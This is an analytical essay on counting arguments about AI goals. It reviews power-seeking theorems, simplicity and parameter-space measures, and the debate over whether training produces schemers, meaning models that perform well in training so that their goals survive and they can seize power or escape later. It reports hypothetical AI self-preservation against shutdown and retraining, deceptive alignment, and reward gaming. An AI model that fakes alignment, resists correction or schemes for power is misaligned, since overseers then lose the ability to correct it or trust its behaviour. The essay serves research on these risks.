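Going right is best in four of the six cases. Whenever death has the highest value, swapping its value with either the cherry's or the apple's makes going right best. The same is true for any three different numbers. With 100 outcomes, 99 of which require staying alive, staying alive would be best in 99% of cases.

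Turner and colleagues' theorem also covers uncertainty about the reward function. For any probability distribution over reward functions, at least as many of its rearranged versions favour going right as favour going left. This is much weaker than Poincaré's result about roulette.

Suppose someone is 90% sure that the agent values death most, and gives the cherry and the apple 5% each. Rearranging the outcomes gives three versions of this distribution, with the 90% on death, the cherry or the apple. Survival is more likely than death in two of the three, as the theorem requires. But the person holds the version with 90% on death, under which the agent will probably go left.

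To get a probability from the theorem, we have to assume that swapping the rewards of two outcomes doesn't change how likely a reward function is. A developer who deliberately rewards an agent for shutting down on request breaks that symmetry. Turner and colleagues point out in a footnote that they count all the rearrangements equally when they say "most", although some may be more likely in practice.

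"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" defines the power of a state as roughly the reward that an optimal agent could get from there, averaged over many reward functions. Suppose the agent can go to any of *n* states and stay there, and each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The average is then *n*/(*n* + 1). Going from one state to two raises it from 0.5 to 0.67, but going from 99 to 100 raises it by only about 0.0001. So the average benefit of adding options to a large set can be tiny, even when most reward functions favour the larger set.

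### What the theorems assume

Turner and colleagues' agents act optimally in a finite, fully observable environment. Turner and Tadepalli dropped optimality and required only that the agent's decisions be retargetable, meaning that whenever the agent would choose death, rearranging the inputs to its decision rule would make it choose a fruit instead.

Many rules qualify, including one that picks an outcome at random, one that always picks the outcome with the lowest value, and one that reads a number from 1 to 6 and chooses death only on a 1. The result therefore depends on there being more outcomes on one side than the other, and doesn't require the agent to want power or even to be sensible.

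Changing what counts as an outcome can reverse the result. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, the player starts on a platform with five possible moves. Turner and Tadepalli assume that every move except climbing down the ladder leads to death. If rewards are assigned to moves, climbing down is best in only one case out of five, so most agents die. If rewards are assigned to the screen the player eventually reaches, most agents climb down, because a player who stays alive can reach far more screens.

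Turner and Tadepalli think developers will want systems they can retarget towards different final outcomes, because such systems are more useful. They also expect better training methods to produce more retargetable behaviour. For example, DQN, an older method, never got out of the first room of the video game Montezuma's Revenge, so changing the reward could not get it to go anywhere else. A method that explores well can learn to reach many rooms, and the reward determines which ones it goes to.

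Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, raises a similar problem about how to count states. He imagines replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states where an agent counts sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, most rearrangements of the rewards favour going there. If the number of states is a good guide to an agent's choices, developers could therefore make the agent safe by telling it about Dreamland. But an agent might regard all these dreams as much the same, in which case the number of states is a poor guide and it hardly matters that shutdown is only one state.

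Dreamland gives the agent real choices, whereas shutdown gives it none. But those choices matter only to an agent that cares which sheep it counts, and we can't learn whether it does by counting states.

None of this shows which goals training selects. Krakovna and Kramar (2023) try to address this in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*. They consider every reward function under which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal, and assume that training gives the agent one of these at random. Then they put the agent in a new situation, from which it can't reach any state it visited in training.

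Rearranging the rewards of unvisited states doesn't affect training, so every rearranged reward function remains a candidate. If the agent cares enough about the future and can reach *n* states that it could keep returning to, at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the candidates favour avoiding shutdown. For *n* = 99, that is 99%.

The random choice is one of the assumptions that Krakovna and Kramar would like future work to relax, and their conclusion depends heavily on it. They assume that training could assign any reward to each unvisited state. Belrose and Pope's parody treated the answers to unseen addition problems in the same way, and its prediction was terrible because networks don't generalize at random. A trained agent might still avoid shutdown, but only if the pattern it learned in training leads it to do so in new situations.

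Turner later rejected this kind of argument as evidence about trained systems. In a memo, he called the counting arguments in two of his own papers irrelevant. He said he had misdirected thousands of hours into proving such theorems because he had thought of reward as what a trained agent tries to get. He argued that, in practice, reward mainly controls how strongly each training step changes the network. He still thought the paper with Tadepalli was informative about agents that choose according to the outcomes they care about.

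### An agent with random desires

In his instrumental convergence thesis, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a wide range of intelligent agents will probably pursue means such as survival, resources and self-improvement, because these are useful for many different final goals. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* tests this thesis on Sia, an imaginary superintelligence with random desires. Each way the world could turn out gets a number for how much Sia wants it, and knowing some of these numbers doesn't help us predict the rest.

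If Sia has only two options, it's equally likely to prefer either, whatever they are. Gallow finds three biases when Sia has more options or faces a series of decisions.

Sia tends to choose options that leave less to chance. Suppose two options each have one certain outcome, while a third has four equally likely outcomes. The third option's value is the average of its four outcomes' values, so it's less often extreme. If the outcomes' values come from a bell curve, Sia chooses the third option about 28% of the time and each of the others about 36%.

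Sia also tends to keep its current desires. Suppose it will choose between two prizes tomorrow, and changing its desires today would make it choose the first. Three outcomes matter: getting the first prize with its old desires, the second prize with its old desires, or the first prize with its new desires. Changing is best only if the last has the highest number, which happens a third of the time. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes the general idea behind this bias, arguing that being rational about means doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

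Finally, Sia tends to make choices that lead to more choices. If it can either take today's prize or wait and choose from 99 others, it will wait 99% of the time, because today's prize has only a 1% chance of being the one Sia wants most.

A bias towards having choices can favour taking deadly risks. Gallow imagines that Sia can either end a game safely or play a round of Russian roulette. If it survives, it faces the same decision again. If the game has at most ten rounds, there are 11 possible plans, and ten of them begin by pulling the trigger. If Sia is equally likely to adopt each plan, it will probably play.

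Gallow concludes that these biases at best weakly support Bostrom's view that superintelligence would probably lead to catastrophe. One critic replied that none of Gallow's models include actions like those on Bostrom's list.

Gallow's measure might also hide a bias towards resources. An agent that wants as many paperclips as possible gives similar values to worlds with similar numbers of paperclips. The measure almost never produces such an agent, or one that wants people to flourish, because it gives every world an unrelated value. Resources are especially useful to agents that want more of something, so a measure that almost never produces these agents may show little bias.

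Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, also finds some truth in the idea that power is useful for many goals, but doubts that it predicts much. We can't always say which of an agent's options gives it more power without knowing something about its goals. Tarsney thinks the idea is more predictive for an agent with a good chance of getting absolute or nearly absolute power. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* adds that arguments like Bostrom's need an account of what it means for an action to promote a goal.

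Even if power would help an agent, the agent might not pursue it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank to get it. The argument for catastrophe requires agents to pursue power far enough to permanently disempower humanity, but the theorems are mainly about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown.

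Thorstad also notes that a system that valued green tea slightly too much would count as misaligned. The class of unintended goals is enormous if it includes every small error of this kind, but most of those goals might be harmless. If we restrict the class to goals that would lead to catastrophe, we'd need a new count.

In his earlier paper, Thorstad describes a person who could help an old lady, insult her, mug her or murder her. Most rearrangements of a decent person's values favour one of the last three, but that's no reason to expect a decent person to choose one of them. The example shows that counting rearrangements is a poor guide to an agent's behaviour once we know something about its values, though it doesn't show that AI training produces decent agents.

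### Goals with short descriptions

Gallow's random desires are mostly long lists of unrelated numbers. A measure based on description length gives much more weight to goals that we can state briefly. Under the universal prior, for example, each extra bit in a goal's description halves the goal's weight.

To show why counting and simplicity agree, Steven Byrnes compared the specifications "The goal is helpfulness" and "The goal is". The second is shorter, and a computer that followed it might use whatever random bits came next in its memory and end up with aardvarks, abacuses or anything else as its goal. It amounts to "Pick a goal at random", a short instruction that allows a great many goals.

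Suppose the space for the goal holds 50 bits, and only one way of filling it specifies helpfulness. Specifying helpfulness then takes 50 more bits than leaving the space open, so helpfulness gets 1/2⁵⁰ of the weight that the open space gets. Counting gives the same answer, because only one of the 2⁵⁰ ways to fill the space is helpfulness. Number and complexity cancel here, as they do with functions.

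Byrnes is right about this, but the result depends on the language used to describe goals. Suppose a network has already learned 1,024 concepts from human writing and can pick out any one of them with 10 bits. If helpfulness is one of these concepts, its share rises from about 1 in 10¹⁵ to about 1 in 1,000. If the network uses the concept so often that it takes only 2 bits, its share could be as high as 1 in 4. To predict goals from description length, we therefore need to know something about how the network represents them.

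Zack Davis, who writes on the forum LessWrong, asked what counting adds if we weight goals by simplicity anyway. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum, answered that anyone who calculates a probability over a finite set does it by counting the cases and multiplying by how likely each one is. Habryka wasn't attached to the term "counting argument" and agreed that some measure is always needed, but he held that most goals are unlike human values under every reasonable measure.

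Davis thought this didn't match what happens when people train networks. In one experiment, a system learned to run to the right-hand end of a video game level, where the coin always was, instead of learning to collect the coin. Moving the coin in a couple of per cent of the training levels fixed the problem. A vast number of strange rules would also have fitted those levels, but they were more complicated than going for the coin, and the system didn't learn them.

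Habryka replied that he had weighted the possibilities by every reasonable account he could find of what networks tend to learn. He said that among the possibilities that fit the training data, the ones he wouldn't want still vastly outweighed the ones he would. Davis asked why the same reasoning doesn't rule out image classifiers, or assistants that can follow instructions in other languages after being trained to follow them in English.

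Davis's question seems hard to answer without giving up part of Habryka's claim. If unwanted generalisations outweigh wanted ones under every reasonable measure, networks should fail at most of the things they do well. A defender of the claim needs to identify a relevant difference between recognising images and having good goals.

One plausible difference is that developers can easily test a classifier on new images, while a system with any of several simple goals might pass every behavioural test. But if the rivals are a few simple goals, the vast number of other goals hardly matters. Suppose the intended goal takes 30 bits to describe and five rivals take 28, 29, 30, 31 and 32 bits. The intended goal then has about 11% of the total weight. If it takes 25 bits instead, and the rivals stay the same, it has about 81%. A change of description language could easily produce this 5-bit difference,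 which is enough to turn a pessimistic forecast into an optimistic one.

### The share of parameter space

We could avoid choosing a language by putting the measure on the network's parameters instead. The size of a goal would be the probability that a network with random parameters behaves as if it had that goal. If gradient descent reached goals roughly in proportion to their size, we could also use these sizes to predict a trained network's goals.

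Turner argued that a repaired counting argument would have to estimate something like this. He reported that Evan Hubinger, who prefers to count parameters, agreed that nobody understands parameter space well enough yet to make the argument effectively.

To put a measure on goals, we'd first need a way to tell which networks have which goal. It's easy to check whether a network adds correctly. But two goals might lead to different behaviour only when a system has real power over people, and developers can't safely create that situation to test them. Many networks would also behave as if they had several goals, or none.

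Even with a perfect test, we couldn't find examples by drawing networks at random, because we shouldn't expect to hit a useful language model by luck. We could instead start from trained networks and measure the volume around them, as Scherlis and Belrose did. But comparing two goals might require accuracy to within a few bits, and an error of just 0.001% in their estimate of 1.2 billion bits for Pythia 31M would be 12,000 bits, or a factor of about 10^3,600 in volume.

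Some errors would cancel if we compared similar networks. For instance, we can reorder the 1,000 units in a layer in about 10^2,567 ways without changing what the network computes, but these reorderings multiply the volume of both goals by about the same factor. Other errors wouldn't cancel. A goal could also have many separate regions of parameter space, most of which no training run has ever found, and we'd have to add up the volumes of all of them.

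The total would also apply only to one network design and one distribution of starting parameters. Developers would still need to know how far the results of gradient descent differ from those expected from volume alone before they could use the total in a forecast.

### Goals as summaries of behaviour

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope make the more basic objection that goals aren't the kind of thing we should spread probability over. They reject goal realism, the view that an AI's goals explain its behaviour. They prefer goal reductionism, the view that an AI learns many habits that different situations trigger, and that saying it has a goal is just a way of summarising them. If they're right, even Huemer's restricted principle of indifference wouldn't apply to goals.

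Realism is most plausible if a network has a goal slot. Carlsmith says some discussions of scheming assume that a model has a separate "goal-achieving engine", so that changing the slot's contents would immediately redirect all its abilities. Byrnes's example also requires something like this, since the computer must be able to pursue whatever it finds in its memory.

Belrose and Pope argue that training is unlikely to build such a slot because it would be inefficient. They quote the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who points out that a fully flexible system has to keep information that is useless for its present goal in case it is useful for another, and can't take shortcuts that work for only one goal. Training a whole network for a task generally works better than assembling it from separate, reusable parts.

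Belrose and Pope add that a system's explicit objective might not describe what it does. In their example, a language model suggests many plans for a hospital operation, and a classifier picks the plan that seems least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. With enough suggestions, the system might choose a plan in which staff clean the room forever and never operate. Belrose and Pope don't expect it to choose a plan to blackmail the hospital's managers, because the classifier was trained on ordinary medical plans, which wouldn't teach it to give blackmail an extreme score. This is a good reason to doubt that every internal objective leads to scheming. It's less reassuring about unintended behaviour in general, since the system could still fail to provide the operation.

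One of their examples comes from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. A frog that snaps at a fly could be trying to catch flies or small black dots. Where nearly all the black dots are flies, both aims lead to the same snaps and the same number of meals. Fodor concluded that natural selection can't favour one aim over the other, and took this to be a problem for the theory.

Belrose and Pope follow the philosopher Alex Rosenberg, who thinks Fodor was wrong to assume that the frog has one precise aim. Evolution only had to produce frogs that behave well in the situations they were likely to meet, and Belrose and Pope think training has a similarly easy task.

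That seems right about the frog in its pond. But if someone rolls black pellets past it, we can ask whether it will snap at them without deciding what it is really trying to do. The worry about AI systems likewise remains when we state it in terms of behaviour, because many patterns of behaviour agree in training and differ later. Belrose and Pope accept that it's an open question which patterns in the training data will have more influence in unfamiliar situations.

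So their objection changes what we should count, though there are still many candidates. If goals only summarise behaviour, we should put the measure on behaviours. The experiments with simple functions are somewhat encouraging here, because networks usually don't learn the countless patterns that fit by accident. They're less reliable when two simple patterns both fit, as the frog's two aims do.

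One reply to the argument about cost is that humans can redirect their goals. A person can use the same planning skills to organise a wedding or a burglary. Evolution evidently favoured this flexibility anyway, and developers want it too, since a system that does many tasks is easier to sell than one that does a single task. Turner and Tadepalli also speculate that changing a person's reward circuitry would change their priorities, and that different rewards would likewise give an advanced AI different internal goals.

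But the human example is better evidence for flexible plans than for a slot that holds final values. Someone who changes jobs can work towards a new employer's aims within a week, but usually keeps the same friends, fears and sense of right and wrong. These are much harder to change, and they affect how the person uses their skills. A language model that follows instructions is flexible in a similar way, because the user's request directs its abilities. Counting the requests people could make doesn't show how training has taught the model to treat them.

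Another reply is that short descriptions of goals often predict behaviour very well. We may not be able to guess a strong chess program's next move, but we can predict that it will beat a beginner, even from a position that is new to it. "It's trying to win" is much shorter than a list of all its moves. Reductionists can accept this, since a summary can be accurate and useful.

Temperature is a useful summary too. It predicts whether ice will melt, although it only describes the average behavior of huge numbers of molecules. Physicists work out how many microstates correspond to each temperature instead of assuming that all temperatures are equally likely. If a goal is real in the way that a temperature is, we can use it to predict what a system will do, but we can't find its probability by listing possible goals, because that probability depends on how many parameter settings produce the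 goal and how readily training reaches them.

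## The argument that schemers outnumber other models

The best-developed counting argument about AI goals concerns schemers, models that perform well in training in order to gain power later. According to the argument, far more goals could lead a model to do this than would lead it to perform well for any other reason, so most models that perform well in training would be schemers.

The conclusion is especially worrying, because a schemer would try to pass any test of its motives that it recognised as a test.

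### Christ, Luther and Pascal

In a 2022 talk, *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Evan Hubinger compared three kinds of model, using an analogy he credits to the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris. Suppose God wants people to follow the Bible. Jesus Christ follows it because he already wants exactly what God wants. Martin Luther follows it because he wants to do whatever it tells him, so he studies it closely. Blaise Pascal would rather do mathematics, but he follows the Bible to avoid going to hell.

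A model like Christ has the developers' goal built in. A model like Luther aims for whatever the developers want and works out the details. A model like Pascal has an unrelated goal and does what the developers want so that training won't change that goal. Hubinger calls this last type deceptive alignment. He assumes that training is varied and demanding enough that all three understand perfectly what the developers want and do it every time, so nobody could tell them apart by watching them in training.

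Hubinger counts one Christ, because only one set of values is the same as God's. He counts several Luthers, because different pointers, such as pointers to two identical copies of the Bible, can lead to the same text. And he counts a huge number of Pascals, because a Pascal can want anything, as long as he wants it in the long run and expects punishment if he disobeys.

It's unclear what this argument counts. Hubinger was asked whether he meant a network's parameters or the function it computes, and he said he usually meant either, because the two matched nearly one to one. But the experiments with seven-input networks found that some functions take up vastly more of parameter space than others. If far more parameter settings implement Christ's goal than a typical Pascal's, the one Christ might take up more of parameter space than all the Pascals combined.

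Hubinger also gave a version of the argument that depends on simplicity, by which he means the length of the code needed to write down what the model does. He imagines a model with three parts: a world model, a procedure for finding good plans, and an objective for those plans to achieve. All three kinds of model need to understand the world and plan well, so he takes the first two parts to be the same in each. Any difference in length then comes from the objective:

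- Christ's objective has to describe everything the developers want.
- Luther's has to contain a pointer that always leads to what they want.
- Pascal's can be the simplest long-term aim there is, such as having as many gold coins as possible.

Suppose Christ, Luther and Pascal take 300, 60 and 20 bits respectively. If each extra bit halves a model's weight, Pascal gets 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion, times the weight of Luther, and 2²⁸⁰ times the weight of Christ. If the developers want something more complicated, Christ's objective gets longer while Pascal's stays the same. Hubinger concludes that deceptive models should eventually outweigh the others.

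Carlsmith complains that discussions of simplicity are often vague about what it means and how training selects for it. He also expects a schemer's goal to be only slightly simpler than other models' goals. A schemer has to do well in training, so it needs detailed concepts of honesty, human values and reward, just as other models do. Once those concepts are in the world model, specifying an objective only requires picking one out. If picking out what the developers want takes 22 bits and picking out gold coins takes 20, Pascal's advantage falls from a factor of a trillion to a factor of four.

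The three-part model also assumes something like a goal slot, which Belrose and Pope think training is unlikely to produce. Hubinger said he didn't necessarily expect real models to have this structure, but he thought conclusions from the simple model would apply to them.

### Carlsmith's premises

Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, states the argument more carefully. Suppose developers reward a model for getting gold coins during each episode, which is roughly the stretch of time over which training pushes the model to do well. Carlsmith describes four kinds of model that could earn a high reward:

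- A training saint wants gold coins during the episode.
- A misgeneralised model wants something else that closely goes along with getting coins, and isn't trying to game its training.
- A reward seeker wants the reward itself.
- A schemer wants something beyond the episode, and earns reward now so that it or other AIs will have more power later.

The first three need fairly specific goals, but a schemer could want paperclips, staples or happiness over all time. To get from there to the conclusion that training will probably produce a schemer, we need six premises:

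1. The model pursues its goals coherently enough to make long plans.
2. It understands that it's in training and how the training works, which researchers call situational awareness.
3. Its goals extend beyond the episode.
4. Performing well in training is a good way to achieve those goals.
5. Far more goals meet these conditions than would make a model perform well for other reasons.
6. Training selects among the models that perform well roughly in proportion to their number.

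The fourth premise depends on conditions that are easy to overlook. In the usual story, the model performs well so that training won't change its goals, then acts on them once it's free to. This strategy makes sense only if the goals survive the rest of training, the model has a reasonable chance of gaining power, and it expects to gain more by waiting than by pursuing its goals immediately. For example, a model that mainly wants to make a few more paperclips this week has little reason to wait.

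Training might also keep changing a schemer's goals. If any long-term goal leads to the same good behaviour, reward does nothing to preserve a particular one, so the model's goal could drift, for example from making paperclips to making staples. A model that wanted paperclips and expected this drift would have less reason to scheme. Carlsmith first heard this objection from the researcher Katja Grace.

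A model might also scheme because AIs with different goals might cooperate, or because it wants AIs to take power even if their goals differ from its own. But as Carlsmith points out, some of these reasons apply only to models with more specific goals, which makes the class of schemers smaller.

Having many possible goals makes the argument robust to the peculiarities of each goal, but not to a problem that affects all of them. If there were 2¹⁰⁰ long-term goals for each alternative, and scheming made sense for only one in a million of them, about 2⁸⁰ goals would remain for each alternative. But if training alters goals so much that scheming is pointless whatever the model wants, nearly the whole count disappears.

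### The strict and hazy versions

Carlsmith calls the direct inference from "there are more schemers" to "training probably selects a schemer" the strict counting argument, and he doesn't trust it. It assumes that gradient descent is equally likely to select each model that performs well. Some models may have an advantage. If we don't know which, we can still treat each as equally likely to be selected, but only if the advantages belong to individual models rather than whole classes.

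In his example, Bob is going out for Mexican, Chinese or Thai food. There might be ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, but Bob may well go to a Mexican restaurant if he prefers Mexican food.

Suppose the area has ten Chinese restaurants, one Mexican and one Thai. If Bob is equally likely to choose each restaurant, there's an 83% chance that he eats Chinese food. If he's equally likely to choose each cuisine, the chance is 33%. Someone who can't decide between these approaches might take the average, which is 58%. Adding another 1,000 Chinese restaurants would raise the first figure to almost 100%, but the average to only about 67%.

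The argument that does persuade Carlsmith, which he calls the hazy counting argument, is a bit like this average. He argues that there seem to be lots of ways for a model to be a schemer and still get a high reward, so we should take seriously the possibility that training will select one unless we have a strong reason to think it won't. The number of ways matters here. Carlsmith wouldn't give the same weight to the idea that a model performs well because it wants the lab's staff to get raises, since that requires one peculiar goal.

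Carlsmith describes the hazy version as "unprincipled and informal". He also worries that he finds it convincing partly because people around him take scheming seriously.

Spreading probability equally over classes of model has the same problem as the stranger's playing card. Schemers would get 25% under Carlsmith's list of four kinds of model, but 33% under Hubinger's list of three. The hazy argument avoids this by not giving a formula, but then we can't tell how much a bigger count should change our estimate. In the strict version, doubling the number of schemers doubles the odds of getting one. If we average over approaches instead, going from 2¹⁰⁰ schemers per non-schemer to 2²⁰⁰ barely changes the odds.

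Carlsmith thinks other arguments for scheming also rely on some version of the count. One is that training may give a model long-term goals by accident, because goals have no time limits by default. Another is that once a model understands its training, the easiest way for training to increase its reward may be to make it a schemer. If schemers' goals are common, one of them is likely close to whatever goal the model already has.

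### What it takes to overcome 100 bits

Carlsmith's ratio of 2¹⁰⁰ schemers to 1 non-schemer is only 100 bits, which 100 steps of gradient descent could cancel if each favoured non-schemers by one bit. Carlsmith makes the comparison that very few people are called Joseph Carlsmith, but people believe him when he says that this is his name.

Suppose one man in ten million has a particular name, and a man with a different name would claim it once in 100 billion introductions. The odds that a man who introduces himself by that name is telling the truth are then 10¹¹ ÷ 10⁷, or 10,000 to 1. But if every other man had a reason to claim the name and always did, the odds would stay at about 1 to ten million.

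Good performance is similarly weak evidence against scheming, because schemers also have a reason to perform well. If schemers and training saints behave identically, reward's contribution to the selection ratio stays at exactly 1 no matter how long training lasts, so the 100 bits must come from something else.

Even a tiny difference could be enough if it acted throughout a long training run. Suppose each step multiplied the odds of a non-schemer by 1.0001. A million steps would then provide 144 bits, more than enough. With a factor of 1.00001, they would provide only 14 bits, and the odds would still be about 2⁸⁶ to 1 in favour of a schemer. Real training adjusts one network rather than letting a population of them compete, so this calculation shows only how sensitive the result is to the size of the difference.

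Carlsmith distinguishes two possible sources of a difference between models, reward and inductive bias. A model with a simpler goal might need fewer parameters to store it, for example, and could use the spare ones to earn more reward. Inductive bias could favour the simpler goal even if both models earned the same reward. Hubinger told him that these are two perspectives on the same question, but Carlsmith thinks the distinction may still be useful. He compares training to a buyer who is looking very hard for the cheapest house and also has some tastes we don't understand. He thinks we should predict the buyer's choice mainly from the prices, which correspond to reward in this comparison.

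Hubinger describes the problem as being some number of bits "underwater". If training favours deception by 10 bits, combining several models might be enough to fix it, but at 10,000 bits, developers may have to change training fundamentally. He doesn't claim to know which is closer to the truth.

### The cost of extra reasoning

A schemer has to do some reasoning that other models can skip. A training saint can go straight for the coins, while a schemer has to work out that getting coins now will help with its plans later. It may also have to look for opportunities to escape.

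Carlsmith imagines a network that can carry out just under 10,000 steps of computation, one after another, on each input. A schemer that uses ten of them to decide to play along with training loses about 0.1% of the computation it could have used to earn reward. He suspects that losing this computation hurts a schemer substantially more than having a simpler goal helps it. Developers might also be able to increase this disadvantage by giving models less time to think or by making real opportunities to escape hard to distinguish from traps.

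However, losing 0.1% of its computation might not reduce a model's reward if the model has plenty to spare. Hubinger agrees that schemers are slower, but he doesn't expect this to help much, because developers build bigger models so that they can do more computation. As evidence, he cites an experiment with translation models of different sizes, in which the smallest models that fitted the training data did worst on new data. He concludes that a strong preference for less computation would make models generalise badly.

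The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion. The models differed in the size of their internal representations, which changes both the number of parameters and the amount of computation. And a developer could discourage unnecessary reasoning without choosing the smallest model that fits.

*Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming*, from late 2025, also doubts that speed matters much for models like DeepSeek-R1, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, because a few sentences of strategy would barely lengthen the chain. It predicts, with 75% confidence, that if one of these models began its reasoning with a short scheming passage, training like R1's wouldn't remove the passage, even with a mild penalty for length.

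The author is less worried for a different reason. Reasoning models learn most of what they know from predicting human text, and people trying hard to solve a maths problem are rarely plotting to take over the world. Reinforcement learning then adds relatively little information, perhaps a few megabytes, most of which is better ways to solve problems. The part that teaches the model to try hard and use what it knows may be only a few kilobytes.

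A kilobyte is about 8,000 bits, so even that small part could easily cancel a 100-bit imbalance or create one. We can't tell from the amount of information alone whether it makes scheming more or less likely. The author thinks it does little to encourage scheming, because a model like R1 can't easily guess how developers will grade its answers and does better by getting good at the task. That could change if developers rewarded models for working out what the developers hope to hear and producing carefully consistent evidence for it.

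### Whether the goal or the understanding comes first

Hubinger also considers what happens if the result of training depends heavily on the order in which a model learns things. Early on, a model might pick up rough substitutes for the intended goal, as did the system that learned to run to the right instead of collecting the coin. Later, it comes to understand that it's in training.

If the model's goal becomes exactly right first, the model ends up like Christ in Hubinger's analogy. It can't earn more reward by scheming, so gradient descent won't turn it into a schemer. Hubinger thinks this order is very unlikely when the intended goal is complicated. As the goal gets closer to being right, each further improvement earns less reward, so training will also improve the model's understanding of the world. Developers typically use far more computation on pretraining, which mostly teaches a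 model about the world, than on the fine-tuning that shapes its goals.

If the model learns what its developers want before its goals match, training could fix the mismatch by giving it a pointer to what they want, as with Luther. Hubinger compares this to a duckling that follows the first thing it sees, which is usually its mother but might be a person. A model's pointer could likewise be slightly off, and training could need many corrections to get it exactly right.

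Alternatively, training could extend the model's rough goal into the distant future. The model would then have a reason to use everything it knows about its developers' wishes, because performing well would help it achieve that goal later. Hubinger thinks this change is the shortest path to good performance. After it, the model performs equally well whatever its long-term goal is, so rewards no longer push the goal towards the intended one.

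This argument relies much less on counting, but Carlsmith questions whether gradient descent can turn a model into a schemer through small changes that each increase its reward. A model that cares slightly about the future may sacrifice some reward now without yet caring enough to scheme. Before a model understands its training, long-term goals reduce its reward whenever they lead to such sacrifices, and developers can add situations that penalise these goals.

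Hubinger's point about diminishing returns also weakens his case. If correcting the last errors in a nearly right goal would earn very little extra reward, so would turning the model into a schemer, and gradient descent would push only weakly toward either. The model's goal may therefore not have to be perfect by the time it understands its training, only close enough to the intended goal that scheming wouldn't earn much more reward.

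How close that is depends on the task. Hubinger guessed that pretraining alone wouldn't make language models deceptive, because predicting text is a simple goal that a model can learn early. He was more worried about later training that rewards something complicated, such as human approval.

### After Belrose and Pope

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope also apply their overfitting parody to the hazy version of the counting argument. There seem to be lots of ways to overfit too, yet networks usually generalise.

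Belrose and Pope also think the known biases of neural networks count against scheming. Deep networks behave somewhat like collections of shallower ones, which would have trouble with long chains of reasoning. Networks also tend to learn functions whose outputs change gradually, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour dramatically when it detects subtle signs that it could escape. They put the probability of scheming arising spontaneously at "perhaps 0.1% or less".

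These considerations seem too weak to support such a low number. A model that writes out its reasoning can combine many shallow steps into a long chain. Language models also constantly have to change their answers abruptly, since adding the word "not" to a question can reverse the right answer.

Carlsmith replied with another story about Bob. This time, the town has 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. It also has 1,000 cinemas, 100 golf courses and one escape room. We learn that Bob went golfing last week because he likes golf more than films. Counting cinemas would have led us to predict wrongly, but we can infer very little from that about where he'll have dinner.

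Carlsmith says that to extend the argument from overfitting to scheming, we'd have to find a property that training favours and schemers lack. Simplicity may explain why networks generalise, but schemers might be simple too. A preference for consistent behaviour may not count against schemers either, because a schemer arguably pursues the same goal during and after training. Carlsmith adds that good evidence about what training favours would matter much more than the dispute over the principle of indifference.

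Turner argued that a count of functions doesn't measure how much of parameter space leads to scheming, but he was discussing only models that developers pretrain and then lightly fine-tune with human feedback. When a commenter described a model that learns to pursue outcomes through a very long period of reinforcement learning, Turner agreed that training such a model could be a very bad idea, though he didn't think it would obviously lead to disaster. Another commenter agreed that light fine-tuning probably wouldn't produce a schemer, but put the chance closer to 5% than 0.1%.

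Ryan Greenblatt, who mostly works on the risks from scheming, suggested counting the quantities that a network already computes, rather than functions. To perform well, a model may have to predict many long-run outcomes, but it needs only one quantity that closely tracks reward. If we picked the model's goal at random from these quantities, we'd be much more likely to get a long-run outcome than the quantity that tracks reward.

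If a model predicts 100 long-run outcomes and has one estimate of its reward, the ratio is 100 to 1, or 6.6 bits, which is far smaller than in most versions of the argument. This count has the advantage of covering things researchers might find inside a network. But training doesn't pick a quantity at random, because acting on the reward estimate would improve performance immediately, whereas acting on a long-run prediction would help only if the model also realised that it should do what training rewards. Greenblatt acknowledged that his argument assumes a goal slot and a model that deliberately tries to do well in training.

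### Separating selection from priors

In December 2025, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed the behavioural selection model, which separates two questions that counting arguments tend to combine. They treat motivations as patterns of thought inside an AI and ask which patterns lead to actions that increase the patterns' own influence over the deployed system. For example, a motivation that leads to high reward is more likely to survive training.

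Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) describes three families of motivation that do about equally well by this standard:

- Fitness-seekers want to have influence in deployment, or something that leads closely to it, such as reward.
- Schemers want something that this influence would help them get.
- Kludges are collections of narrower motivations that together produce the same behaviour, such as flattering users and writing code to pass specific tests.

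All three behave in roughly the way that training most rewards, so training can't select between them by behaviour. Redwood Research calls the remaining influences "implicit priors". In the odds formula, we can split the selection ratio into a part that depends on behaviour and a part that depends on everything else about training. For these families, the behavioural part is about 1. The odds therefore depend on the other part and the measure ratio, which together make up the prior.

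A count of schemers can affect this model only through the prior, and it is uninformative there until someone connects it to how easily a network acquires each goal, as Habryka also argued.

The prior may favour fitness-seekers over schemers. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* argues that fitness-seekers have simple goals that work throughout training, and don't need the extra reasoning that scheming requires. This is close to Carlsmith's argument about speed, but it compares schemers with another kind of unintended model, so it doesn't make the intended goal more likely.

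The intended model may not be among the best performers. Hubinger assumed that Christ (the intended model) and Pascal (the schemer) would follow the Bible equally well. But if developers sometimes reward a model for cheating, a schemer that cheats will get more reward than an honest model that refuses to. Small differences can add up in favor of either model. If the schemer had an advantage of 0.01% per step, it would add up to 144 bits over a million steps. Correcting the rewards could therefore matter more than anything we could learn by counting goals.

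The behavioural selection model also leaves out some important influences. A system might change its goals by reflecting on them, or pick up new ones from other AIs after training ends.

### How likely is scheming?

Hubinger's best guess in 2022 was that training would produce deceptive models by default, but he didn't give a probability. In *How will we update about scheming?*, Greenblatt (2025) put the chance at about 25% for the first AIs that could replace top human experts. The table compares his estimate with others, which are about different systems.

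| Source | Systems in question | Probability of scheming |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, 2023 | Somewhat better than human, goal-directed and aware of their situation, trained by standard methods on long, varied tasks | About 25% |
| *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, 2024 | Future AI systems in which scheming would have to arise spontaneously | 0.1% or less |
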